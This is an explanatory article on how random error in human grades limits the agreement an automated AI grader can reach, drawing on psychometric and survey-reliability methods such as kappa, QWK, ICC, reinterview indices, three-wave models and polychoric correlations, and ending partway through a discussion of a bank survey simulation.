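# Estimating the ceiling that human grader disagreement sets on automated AI evaluation, and where the estimate fails

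## What a grade on an ordinal scale contains

Open-ended AI outputs such as summaries, advice or explanations usually have no answer key. Developers and researchers commonly assess them by asking people, called *graders*, to score them, often from 1 to 5. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an *automated grader*, a model (usually a language model) that takes an output and scoring instructions and returns a grade. Before relying on one, they have it score a sample that people have also scored and measure how closely the two sets of grades agree.

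Automated grades almost never match human grades completely. The automated grader may be judging badly, or the human grades may contain error. If that error is unpredictable, even a perfect automated grader would fail to match the human grades. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest agreement with the recorded human grades that a perfect grader could reach. Without an estimate of it, a developer who sees mediocre agreement cannot tell whether to fix the automated grader or distrust the human grades.

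Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same problem in grading essays by language learners. Three inexpensive language models matched the human label in 14%, 15% and 30% of cases, while a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters in 51%. The models also graded low, with none putting more than about 4% of cases in the top two levels, where the human labels put 36%. The models may have read the rubric too literally, lacked conventions that only the human raters knew, shared habits from training or been reluctant to give top marks, but the data could not show which of these contributed.

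Noisy human labels cannot be the whole explanation, because another automated grader in the same comparison, Perplexity's Decider, reached 51% on the same essays in one of its setups. But the labels were also imprecise, because each was an average rounded to a whole level, and nearly half of the averages lay exactly halfway between two levels. In another setup, the Decider graded 0.46 of a level below the labels when halves were rounded up, and the gap disappeared when they were rounded down.

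### The parts of one grade

Suppose a chatbot gives a correct but tiresomely long explanation of how vaccines work, and graders score its helpfulness from 1 to 5. This is an *ordinal scale*, which means the categories have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, describes a standard model of how such grades arise. The answer's quality is a point on a continuous line. Each grader has four *thresholds* on that line, the points at which the grader moves from one category to the next. Grading also varies randomly, so the model gives the probability of each grade. The probability of a grade of k or higher is σ(quality − threshold for k), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

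Suppose the answer's quality is 0.8 and a typical grader's thresholds are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, deliberately spaced unevenly. This grader gives a 5 with probability 23%, a 4 with 34%, a 3 with 28% and something lower with 14%, for an average of 3.6. If the typical grader represents the whole population of graders, 3.6 is the answer's *true score*, the average grade it would get if that population graded it endlessly. A true score can still be wrong. If the whole population overrates long answers, the true score includes that bias, and more grading by the same kind of people won't reveal it.

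Now take a stricter grader whose thresholds all lie one unit higher. The same formula gives an average of 3.0 for the same answer. The difference of −0.6 comes from this grader's *severity*, a stable tendency to score lower or higher than others. On one particular afternoon the strict grader gives the answer a 2. That recorded grade breaks down into a true score of 3.6, a severity effect of −0.6 and a remainder of −1.0. Asking the same grader again and again would average the remainder away but leave the severity in place. Error that keeps returning in the same direction is *systematic error*, of which severity is one example. The remainder is *non-systematic error*, the part of a grade that varies unpredictably around the true score and averages out over repetitions. (Over many different graders severity averages out as well, so the line between the two kinds depends on what exactly one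 repeats.)

The same difference in severity on the underlying line can change the average grade by different amounts, depending on the quality of the answer. For an excellent answer, with quality at 3.5, the typical grader averages 4.8 and the strict one 4.5. The gap is 0.3, compared with 0.6 in the earlier example, because grades cannot go above 5. Several recent papers therefore model the thresholds directly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits such a model to 1-to-5 ratings of summaries, separately for human and language-model raters, with one term for each rater's severity and another for each step between neighbouring grades. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced numbers can reverse the effects a researcher estimates, and that more data will not correct the error. The Stanford AIMS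 Lab chapter considers this treatment usually defensible when there are five or more categories at roughly even distances. Most of the agreement measures in common use treat grades as evenly spaced.

### Ten outputs and two graders

The table below shows invented grades for ten outputs. A and B are human graders. Row C is A's grades minus one point each, and can represent an automated grader that is harsher than A but otherwise identical.

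| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Grader C (A minus 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A and B give the same grade to six of ten outputs, so their *exact agreement* is 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A and B each give the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the outputs. Two people assigning grades at random in those proportions would agree 26% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieve, which here is (0.60 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.46.

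The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. Both graders average 3.5. Multiplying A's difference from 3.5 by B's for each output gives ten products that sum to 8.5. Each grader's squared differences sum to 10.5, so the correlation is 8.5 / 10.5 = 0.81.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) also corrects for chance, but it weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. A and B differ by one point on four outputs, which makes the mean squared difference 0.4. Pairing every grade of A's with every grade of B's, regardless of output, gives a mean squared difference of 2.1. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 2.1, or 0.81, the same as the correlation. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two are equal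 when both graders have the same average and the same spread of grades, and that unequal averages lower QWK but don't affect the correlation.

Grader C shows how far this can go.

| Measure | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.81 | 0.68 |

C never gives the same grade as A, but their grades correlate perfectly. QWK falls between the rate of exact agreement, which is 0, and the correlation, which is 1. The mean squared difference between their grades is 1, compared with 3.1 for random pairing, so QWK is 1 − 1 / 3.1 = 0.68.

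The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is a family of measures built on the same idea as the true score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the variance of interest, here the real differences between outputs, divided by the sum of that variance and all the unwanted variance. An ICC near 1 means that grades differ mainly because the outputs differ. The consistency version leaves out constant differences between graders, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as unwanted variance. For A and C, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.70. Liljequist and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of gap, with consistency higher than absolute agreement, as a sign of systematic error.

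Whether B or C is the better substitute for A depends on how the grades are used. C ranks the ten outputs exactly as A does. But with a pass mark of 4, A and B pass the same five outputs, while C passes only two. Adding a point to each of C's grades makes them identical to A's. No such rule corrects B's grades, because of the three outputs that A graded 3, B gives one a 2 and the other two a 3.

The ceiling therefore always depends on the measure. An automated grader that estimated the vaccine answer's true score perfectly, at 3.6, could report 3.6 if the measure were a correlation, but would have to choose a whole number if the measure were exact agreement. Its best choice would be 4. The typical human grader gives this answer a 4 only about a third of the time, so the automated grader would still fail to match about two in three recorded grades.

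Published evaluations show the same dependence. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations where the verdict is "A", "B" or "tie", *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found exact agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for each of 21 automated graders. Those verdicts are not ordinal grades. On an ordinal scale, exact agreement can also understate how closely graders agree, because it counts a near miss the same as a distant one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses QWK for that reason, and reports 0.84 between its automated grader and the experts' combined labels, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts. In *RECITE* (2026), which tests models on revising eligibility criteria, one automated grader reached a QWK of 0.69 with experts on a 0-to-4 scale but a kappa of only 0.29 on a yes-or-no verdict, though that kappa has a very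 wide margin of error.

The choice of agreement measure can decide which automated graders pass. Of 54 language models in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 correlated with human grades at 0.80 or more, but only 27 also passed a test based on kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the error alongside the correlation, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can correlate highly with human grades and still be far from them. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested whole dialogues instead of essays, their three language models matched the labels less often than the human raters did (47% to 57% of cases against 65%) but had a higher average QWK (0.35 against 0.29).

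In De Raadt and colleagues' data, however, the choice between QWK and the correlation coefficients seldom changed the conclusion about reliability. They also found that these measures stay close when the two raters' averages and spreads are similar. Automated graders often don't meet that condition, as the low essay grades show. QWK also squares the distance between grades, such as a 2 and a 4, which assumes equal spacing that an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Some psychometricians advise against weighted kappas altogether because the weights are so hard to justify.

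Measured agreement also depends on what the grades are compared with. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined a test in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The language model agreed with the students' median at 0.28 (on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure), while the students agreed with one another at only 0.23, so the model seemed to beat them. But a median of nine grades is a steadier target than any single student's grade. When each student was compared with the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40. The model now scored below the students, but with so few pieces of code the difference was not statistically significant.

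### The same items on three scales

Even when the agreement measure is fixed, agreement varies with the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models grade 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They graded every item three times, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and the students used the scales in random order. The benchmarks ranged from fairly objective tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are, to open-ended ones, such as rating chatbot answers. The final column gives the absolute-agreement ICC between the average human grade and the average model grade.

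| Scale | ICC of the human panel | ICC of the model panel | ICC, humans with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

Agreement between the humans and the models changed by about 0.05 across the scales, even though the items, people and models stayed the same. The models agreed with one another best on the 0-to-10 scale, where they agreed least with the humans, so disagreement among the models doesn't seem to explain the change. Among the six men, the ICC fell from 0.904 on the shortest scale to 0.836 on the middle one, while among the six women it hardly moved (0.933 and 0.932). The men's agreement with the models also fell further than the women's. Because the groups are small, this is only a hint that some of the lost agreement came from the human grades.

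The evidence does not support a general rule in favour of 0 to 5. Chatbot answers did best on 0 to 10 (0.570, against 0.517 on 0 to 5) and sentence similarity did best on 0 to 100 (0.928, against 0.905 on 0 to 5), though with 25 items per benchmark such differences are uncertain. Graders could also give fractional grades such as 3.7, so the experiment tested the numerical range of a scale, not how people grade when they must choose among six or eleven fixed categories.

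On the 0-to-5 scale, the average gap between humans and models was smaller for chatbot answers (8.5% of the range) than for sentence similarity (10.2%), yet the ICC was much lower (0.517 versus 0.905). This can happen because an ICC compares error with the real differences between items. When the items are nearly equal in quality, even small errors are large relative to those differences and lower the ICC. An agreement figure therefore depends on the sample of outputs as well as on the measure and the scale.

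Suppose a developer has fixed all of these and has also corrected any constant offset, as adding one point to every grade does for C. Some disagreement will remain, like that between A and B. An automated grader that judges the outputs better might remove part of it. How much would remain even with the best possible automated grader?

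## How survey researchers measure random response error

The ceiling depends on how large the random error in the human grades is. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook chapter on testing, treats an observed score as one draw from the distribution of scores that repeated measurement would produce. A developer usually has only one or two grades per output, which makes the spread of that distribution hard to estimate.

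Survey researchers usually have no record to check people's opinions against, so they ask the same people two or three times and compare the answers. The comparison is complicated because people remember their earlier answers and sometimes change their minds.

### Reinterviews and the index of inconsistency

The US Census Bureau has long interviewed some respondents twice. Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker published the model behind its analysis of these reinterviews in 1964. *Simple Response Variance* (Biemer, 2004) explains the model by comparing answers to coin tosses. Each person has a coin that lands on "yes" with their own probability P, and every interview is a fresh toss. The variance of one person's answers is P(1 − P), which is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 0.25 for someone who says "yes" half the time. The *simple response variance* is the average of P(1 − P) over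 the population.

Researchers can't observe P, but they can estimate the average of P(1 − P), the simple response variance, by interviewing each person twice. A person's two answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P), because they can be "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes". The share of people whose answers differ, called the *gross difference rate*, is therefore on average twice the simple response variance.

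The *index of inconsistency* is the simple response variance divided by the total variance of single answers, which is p(1 − p) if a share p of all answers are "yes". The index is 0 when each person always gives the same answer. It is 1 when everyone has the same probability of answering "yes", so that differences in their answers are due only to chance. Reliability is one minus the index.

In practice, the share of "yes" answers differs a little between the two interviews, so the usual estimate of the index is the gross difference rate divided by the disagreement rate expected by chance. One minus this ratio is Cohen's kappa.

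In Biemer's main example, the US Census Bureau asked 40,519 people about their race during a 1998 census rehearsal, then asked them again afterward.

| | Second answer: several races | Second answer: one race |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: several races | 429 | 2,328 |
| First answer: one race | 956 | 36,806 |

About 92% of people gave the same answer twice. Very few people chose several races in either round, so two sets of random answers in the same proportions would have disagreed only 9.8% of the time. The observed disagreement was 8.1%, so the index is 8.1 / 9.8, or 0.83, and kappa is 0.17. Of the people who first chose several races, 84% chose a single one the second time. The gap between agreement and kappa can be even wider in small studies. *Determining known-group validity and test-retest reliability in the PEQ* tested an exercise questionnaire on 42 people and found 95% agreement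 on one item, with a kappa of −0.03.

The index estimates random error correctly only if the two interviews are *parallel*, meaning that they have the same error probabilities and errors in one are independent of errors in the other. The race question fails the first condition. People filled in the first form themselves, while interviewers asked the question the second time, and the share choosing several races fell from 6.8% to 3.4%. An index of 0.83 shows that something was wrong with the pair of measurements, but not which of the two was wrong.

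The kind of error a second interview can measure also depends on how it is conducted. *On the quality of reinterview data* (Biemer and Forsman, 1992) describes how the Bureau split the reinterviews for its labour force survey into two groups. In one, interviewers resolved any discrepancy with the respondent to get a more accurate answer, which allowed an estimate of bias. In the other, they asked the questions again independently of the first interview, which allowed an estimate of random error. Similarly, to estimate random error in human grades, a grade that two graders agree on after discussion can't replace a second independent grade.

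With more than two categories, the index becomes one minus the version of Cohen's kappa that counts every mismatch equally, which suits ordinal answers poorly. Graders A and B from the ten-output example never differ by more than one point, but their index is 0.54. Using QWK instead gives 0.19. *The Prostate Care Questionnaire for Carers* reports that carers who changed their answers also tended to move to the neighbouring option, such as from "good" to "very good", and that the less consistent questions were those with more answer options.

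### Memory and change between two rounds

For answers on a numerical scale, the simplest estimate of reliability is the correlation between two rounds, known as *test-retest reliability*. Suppose the reliability R is the same in both rounds. If s is the correlation between people's true scores in the two rounds and c is the correlation between their errors, the observed correlation is

r = R × s + (1 − R) × c.

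The observed correlation equals R if true scores keep their relative positions (s = 1) and errors are independent (c = 0). Real change lowers s and makes the question look less reliable than it is. Memory makes the question look more reliable than it is, because someone who repeats an earlier answer also repeats its error, which raises c.

Suppose the reliability is 0.72. If true scores correlate at 0.83 between rounds and errors are independent, the observed correlation is 0.60. If nobody's true score changes but errors correlate at 0.5, it is 0.86. If true scores correlate at 0.83 and errors at 0.43, it is 0.72, which matches the reliability only because the two distortions cancel. A single correlation can't distinguish these cases.

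Errors can also correlate for reasons other than memory. Biemer points out that people may misread a question the same way both times, even when they work out their answer afresh. In the coin model, a correlation of c between the errors multiplies the expected gross difference rate by 1 − c, so the index comes out too low. Sijtsma and Pfadt, in *Rejoinder the future of reliability*, discuss an argument that classical test theory, the theory behind these formulas, cannot test its assumption that the errors of different items are uncorrelated. Researchers have to justify that assumption from the design of the study.

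The obvious remedy is to wait long enough for people to forget their answers but not long enough for them to change their minds. Nobody knows in advance how long that is, and respondents don't always answer on schedule. In *Psychometric properties and validation of the Opening Minds Stigma Scale*, the gap between a person's two questionnaires ranged from 6 to 123 days. The researchers dropped people with unusually short or long gaps, which left 26 of the original 48.

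### Three rounds

A third round lets researchers separate random error from real change. Both weaken the correlation between two rounds, but real change accumulates over time, so it weakens the correlation more when the rounds are further apart, while independent random error weakens it equally however far apart they are. *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data* (Alwin, 1989) sets out this model, which builds on Heise (1969) and Wiley and Wiley (1970).

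Let R again be the reliability, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between true scores in adjacent rounds. The model assumes that the true score in round 3 depends on the true score in round 1 only through round 2. The correlation between true scores in rounds 1 and 3 is then s₁₂ × s₂₃. If errors are independent, the three observed correlations are

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃.

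Multiplying the first two gives R² × s₁₂ × s₂₃, and dividing by the third leaves R. So

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

Suppose answers correlate at 0.6 between rounds 1 and 2 and between rounds 2 and 3, but at 0.5 between rounds 1 and 3. The reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 0.72, whereas the test-retest estimate from the first two rounds would be 0.60. Dividing the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 by the correlation between rounds 2 and 3 gives a true-score correlation of 0.83 between rounds 1 and 2, which measures how much people changed. The true-score correlation between rounds 2 and 3 is also 0.83, so without random error, rounds 1 and 3 would correlate at 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. Multiplying this by the reliability of 0.72 returns the observed 0.5.

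Heise assumed that reliability is the same in every round. Wiley and Wiley assumed instead that the amount of random error is the same, so reliability can vary if people's true scores become more or less spread out. Both assumptions give the same estimate for round 2, because the reliabilities of rounds 1 and 3 cancel out of the formula even if all three reliabilities differ.

The result is much more sensitive to the other assumptions. If memory adds 0.05 to each correlation between adjacent rounds but has faded between rounds 1 and 3, the estimate rises from 0.72 to 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.5, or almost 0.85. The estimate is too low if part of the attitude is permanent and part fluctuates, because rounds 1 and 3 are then more alike than the model predicts. For example, if the true reliability is 0.72 and true scores correlate at 0.8 between adjacent rounds and 0.75 between rounds 1 and 3 (the model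 predicts 0.64), the formula gives only 0.61.

### Separating random error from the effect of the format

Repeating a question also repeats its format. Some people avoid the ends of an 11-point scale and others favour them, and they do so in every round. In a three-wave panel, which interviews the same people three times, these habits count as part of the true score. A *multitrait-multimethod* experiment separates the habits from the true score by asking about several topics, each in several formats. Campbell and Fiske proposed the design in 1959, and Frank Andrews applied it to survey questions in the 1980s. Willem Saris and colleagues later used many such experiments to build SQP, a tool that predicts a survey question's quality from its wording, answer scale and other features.

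Alwin's example is a 1978 survey that asked Americans how satisfied they were with their home, their standard of living and their life as a whole. Respondents rated each topic on two different 7-point scales and on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. The model treats each answer as the sum of an attitude, a reaction to the format and a random error. Two answers about the same topic in different formats share only the attitude. Two answers about different topics in the same format share the reaction to the format, and the two attitudes may also be related.

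The invented correlations below show how the parts come apart, assuming for simplicity that they are equally large for every question.

| Pair of answers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same topic, different formats | 0.60 |
| Different topics, same format | 0.40 |
| Different topics, different formats | 0.30 |

The attitude accounts for 60% of the variance in an answer. Sharing a format raises the correlation between answers on different topics from 0.30 to 0.40, so reactions to the format account for 10%. The remaining 30% is random error. SQP's *FAQ* defines reliability as the share of variance that is not random error, here 0.70. It defines validity as the share of the true-score variance that doesn't come from the format, here 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86. The quality of the question is reliability times validity, or 0.60.

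With only two topics and two formats, the calculation requires that people's reactions to the formats be unrelated to their attitudes and to each other. It also requires independent errors, which is a strong assumption when people answer nearly the same question two or three times in one interview.

Reliability is the relevant figure for an agreement ceiling if the automated grader has to match grades on the same scale, because a reaction to the format is predictable when all graders share it. But if half the graders avoid the top mark and half don't, nobody can predict that difference from the output alone.

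### The reliability of 96 attitude questions

In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick (1991) estimated how reliable single answers are by applying the three-wave model to 96 questions from five American panels. Most of the questions came from the National Election Studies (NES), which ask about politics, and the rest came from two small panels of the General Social Survey (GSS).

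| Panel | Time between interviews | Questions | People | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES 1956–60 | 2 years | 9 | 1,132 | 0.505 |
| NES 1972–76 | 2 years | 51 | 1,320 | 0.505 |
| NES 1980 | about 4 months | 23 | 769 | 0.692 |
| GSS 1973 and 1974 | 1 to 2 months | 13 | 195 each | 0.721 |

Reliability averaged 0.58 across all 96 questions, so about two fifths of the variance in answers to a typical question was random error. Questions about political candidates and party loyalty were the most reliable, at a little over 0.7. Questions about whether ordinary people have any influence on politics averaged 0.48.

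Reliability was higher when the interviews were closer together, even though the model is supposed to remove the effect of real change. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that respondents remembered their earlier answers, and consider the estimates from the two-year panels more accurate. The panels also covered different topics, but the pattern holds for policy questions alone, whose reliability averaged 0.46 and 0.49 in the two-year panels, 0.61 in the 1980 panel and 0.73 in the GSS. The policy questions also differed between panels, so the size of the memory effect remains uncertain.

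Rating scales with three or more points were generally more reliable the longer they were, although nine-point scales were not visibly more reliable than seven-point ones. Two-point questions did better than this trend would suggest, perhaps because people know which side they are on more reliably than how strongly they feel. Three-point scales were less reliable than two-point and four-point ones, and five-point rating scales also fell below the trend. Agree-or-disagree questions were about equally reliable with two options or five.

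Labels seemed to make a larger difference. Seven-point scales with a verbal label on every point had an average reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for those with labels only at the ends. This comparison rests on only 13 questions, which limits its use for designing grading instructions. The topic may also explain part of the gap, because the questions that placed people between liberal and conservative had full labels, while most policy questions didn't. Andrews's earlier multitrait-multimethod experiments found lower reliability with full labels, but his questions mixed attitudes with facts, so the two results are hard to compare. Both studies found that three-point scales did poorly.

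Reliability also varied with respondents' education. In the 1980 panel, average reliability rose from 0.61 among people who had not finished secondary school to 0.77 among college graduates. A reliability figure therefore depends on both the question and the population answering it, so a developer can't apply the figure for one pool of graders to another.

### Ordinal answers and the underlying continuum

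The correlations in the three-wave and multitrait-multimethod models treat the categories 1 to 5 as evenly spaced numbers. A *polychoric correlation* instead treats the categories as ranges on an underlying continuum, separated by thresholds, as in the vaccine example. It assumes that the two underlying variables are jointly normal, and the researcher finds the correlation between them that best reproduces the observed table of answers. When each question has only two categories, it is called a *tetrachoric correlation*.

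Alwin and Krosnick report that polychoric correlations generally gave higher reliability estimates for their 96 questions, but led to the same conclusions about which kinds of question were more reliable. The choice of correlation therefore hardly matters for comparing question formats, but it matters a great deal for setting a ceiling, because a ceiling depends on the level of reliability.

Psychometricians have argued about the same choice for *Cronbach's alpha*, which estimates the reliability of a total score from the number of items and how strongly they are related. *Ordinal alpha* uses the same formula with polychoric correlations. *Estimating ordinal reliability for Likert-type and ordinal item response data* (Gadermann, Guhn and Zumbo, 2012) compared the two on teachers' yes-or-no ratings of 43,644 kindergarten children. On the three items about physical independence, teachers said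 "yes" for 92% to 98% of the children. The average correlation between these items was 0.26 using ordinary correlations and 0.65 using tetrachoric ones. Cronbach's alpha was 0.46 and ordinal alpha was 0.85.

Gadermann and colleagues support ordinal alpha by citing simulations in which it recovered the theoretical reliability well, while Cronbach's alpha fell short, especially with few categories or lopsided answers. But the simulations defined theoretical reliability as the reliability of the unobserved continuous variables behind the answers. They show that ordinal alpha estimates that reliability well, and Gadermann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinal alpha describes those variables.

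Chalmers (2018), in *On Misconceptions and the Limited Usefulness of Ordinal Alpha*, objects to reporting ordinal alpha as the reliability of a test. He considers it hypothetical and compares it to the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a test would be if it were longer. Ordinal alpha predicts how reliable the test might be with many more answer categories. Some applied researchers now report both coefficients, as in *Assessing the maturity of the healthcare system for integrated care*.

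Chalmers's argument is the stronger one for an agreement ceiling, because the automated grader has to match grades that people recorded in categories, and some information was already lost when they did so. SQP counts this loss as *categorisation error* and includes it in the unreliability of a question.

Suppose the underlying judgements behind two independent gradings of the same output follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.80. The table shows what happens when the graders must sort those judgements into categories. The last column uses the rule, which Alwin and Krosnick also state, that no predictor can correlate with a measurement more highly than the square root of the measurement's reliability.

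| What the graders record | Correlation between two gradings | Highest possible correlation with one grading |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying judgement itself | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Five categories, containing 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% of outputs | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pass or fail, with 50% passing | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Pass or fail, with 95% passing | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A polychoric or tetrachoric correlation would recover 0.80 in every row, and a developer who used it would mistakenly set every ceiling at 0.89. The mistake is small with five well-filled categories but large with a pass rate of 95%, where an automated grader that correlated at 0.68 with the human verdicts would be perfect, yet the developer would conclude that it needed much improvement. The polychoric figure is still useful for deciding whether a finer scale is worth the trouble, as long as the underlying distribution is roughly normal.

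Very high published reliability figures therefore don't necessarily mean that recorded answers agree closely. *Adaptation, further development and evaluation of the measurement properties*, which tested a Swedish questionnaire about home care, reported an ordinal alpha of 0.97 for all the items in one survey. On retest, the total score had an ICC of 0.79 and the twelve single items had ICCs between 0.53 and 0.68. Ordinal alpha was higher partly because it uses polychoric correlations, and partly because it compares items within one round and so misses changes from one day to the next. The total score had a higher ICC than the single items because a total over twelve items is steadier than any one of them.

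### Models without a continuum

*Latent class models* assume that each person belongs to a true category, rather than having a position on a continuum, and that each round of questions has its own probabilities of misclassifying them. This suits data like the answers about race, where the two rounds plainly differed in accuracy.

A table of two yes-or-no rounds supplies three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the true share of "yes" and, for each round, the probabilities of a false "yes" and a false "no". Hui and Walter solved this in 1980 by using two groups of people. If the groups have different true shares but the same error probabilities, there are six proportions and six unknowns. The errors in the two rounds must still be independent, given the true category.

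Biemer applied this to the race data, using Hispanic and non-Hispanic people as the two groups. The index of inconsistency for choosing several races was 0.45 for the first round and 0.94 for the second, so the reinterview seemed to be the main source of the inconsistency. He then fitted a more detailed model that used all five race categories and allowed for differences between places, and got 0.67 and 0.92. The reinterview is the less consistent round in both models, but the estimate for the first round depends heavily on the choice of model.

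Latent class models can also reveal errors that a single reliability figure doesn't show. The US drug survey asked about marijuana use in the past year in several ways during one interview. On average from 1994 to 1996, one question missed 7.7% of actual users and another missed 1.2%, yet their indices of inconsistency were similar, at 0.09 and 0.11. Only about 8% of people were users, so missing some of them added little to the overall variance. Graders who look for rare but serious faults in AI outputs could likewise seem quite reliable overall while regularly missing those faults.

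### From survey answers to grades

Survey designs must be adapted for grading, because a survey respondent both holds the attitude and reports it. In grading, the quality belongs to the output and a grader reports it, so a repeat measurement can come from the same grader or a different one.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns outputs to many graders, and true scores account for 60% of the variance in grades, stable differences between graders for 15%, and within-grader noise for 25%. If the same grader scores each output again after forgetting the first grade, the two rounds correlate at 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.60 if a different grader does the second round. A developer who wants to predict grades from this whole population of graders needs the 0.60 figure, but a test-retest study with the same graders would give 0.75.

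Grading has one advantage over surveys, because a saved output doesn't change between rounds. Any change in its grade must therefore come from the graders, such as a shift in their standards.

| In a survey | In grading AI outputs | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent, who holds the attitude | Output | The text stays fixed, so its quality can't change between rounds. |
| Respondent, who reports the attitude | Grader | Repeats by the same grader leave that grader's severity in place. |
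| Interviewer who questions many people | Grader who scores many outputs | One person's habits can affect many grades in the same direction. |
| Question and answer format | Grading criterion, instructions and scale | A different scale or set of instructions needs its own reliability estimate. |
| Wave | Grading round | Rounds need the same instructions and independent grades. |
| Memory of an earlier answer | Recognition of an output | Grades look more reliable than they are. |
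| Real change of attitude | Change in a grader's standards | Correlations between rounds can fall although the outputs are the same. |
| Reinterview that resolves discrepancies | Discussion that ends in an agreed grade | The result can help to estimate bias but not random error. |

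## Estimating the ceiling from one round of answers

All of these designs need repeated measurements, but most grading data contain only one human grade per output. A method that works with a single round would save a lot of money. *What can be learned from satisfaction assessments?* (Cohen, Lamba and Reddy, 2020) proposes one for customer surveys, where each person also answers only once.

### Matching a simulation to a bank's survey

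In December 2018 a large retail bank asked its customers whether they would recommend it to a friend or colleague, on a scale from 1 to 10. The data cover 10,000 customers. The bank classes customers who answer 9 or 10 as "promoters", 7 or 8 as "passives", and 1 to 6 as "detractors". It also knows each customer's demographics and use of its products, so it can train a model to predict the category. Randomness in the answers limits how accurate such a model can be.

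To find that limit, Cohen and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers with true scores spread evenly from 1 to 10. Each simulated answer is the true score plus random whole-number noise. With noise of ±1, a customer with a true score of 6 answers 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. Answers above 10 count as 10 and answers below 1 count as 1, so a customer with a true score of 10 answers 9 a third of the time and 10 otherwise.

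They then counted how often the answer lands in the same category as the true score, giving the three categories equal weight. For noise of ±1 the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

- In the bottom category, true scores of 1 to 5 always stay there and a 6 stays two times in three, which makes 5.67 / 6, or 0.94.
- In the middle category, a 7 and an 8 each stay two times in three, which makes 0.67.
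- In the top category, a 9 stays two times in three and a 10 always stays, which makes 0.83.

The average of the three is 0.81, and Cohen and colleagues report about 0.8. The table extends the calculation to higher noise levels. Its third column gives the typical error of a linear regression that predicts the answers from the true scores. This is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

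| Noise | Balanced accuracy | Regression error (points) | Average answer for a true score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 9.67 |
| ±2 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 9.40 |
| ±3 | 0.60 | 1.73 | 9.14 |

To link the simulation to the real survey, Cohen and colleagues fitted a regression to the bank's data, predicting each customer's answer from demographics and product use. They then found that simulated noise of about ±2.5 produces a regression error of the same size. At that noise level their simulated accuracy is about 0.65 (the midpoint of the last two rows of the table is 0.63), and they take this as the upper limit for any model of the bank's data. They point out that a model with an accuracy of 0.55 would then have reached 0.55 / 0.65, or 85%, of what is achievable.

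That 85% overstates the model's performance even if the ceiling is right, because it includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing among three balanced categories would give an accuracy of 0.33, which is already 51% of the ceiling. The model gains 0.22 over chance out of a possible 0.32, or 68%.

### Why a weak model lowers its own ceiling

The simulated regression predicts answers from the true scores, so all of its error is noise, apart from a small misfit at the ends of the scale. The bank's regression uses only demographics and product use. Two customers of the same age with the same accounts can differ greatly in satisfaction, and the regression error includes that difference. By equating the two errors, Cohen and colleagues in effect assume that each customer's true satisfaction can be predicted exactly from the bank's records.

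Suppose the real noise is only ±1, so the ceiling is 0.81. If the predictors leave about 30% of the variance in true scores unexplained, the regression error is as large as it would be with perfect predictors and noise of ±3. The estimated ceiling is then 0.60.

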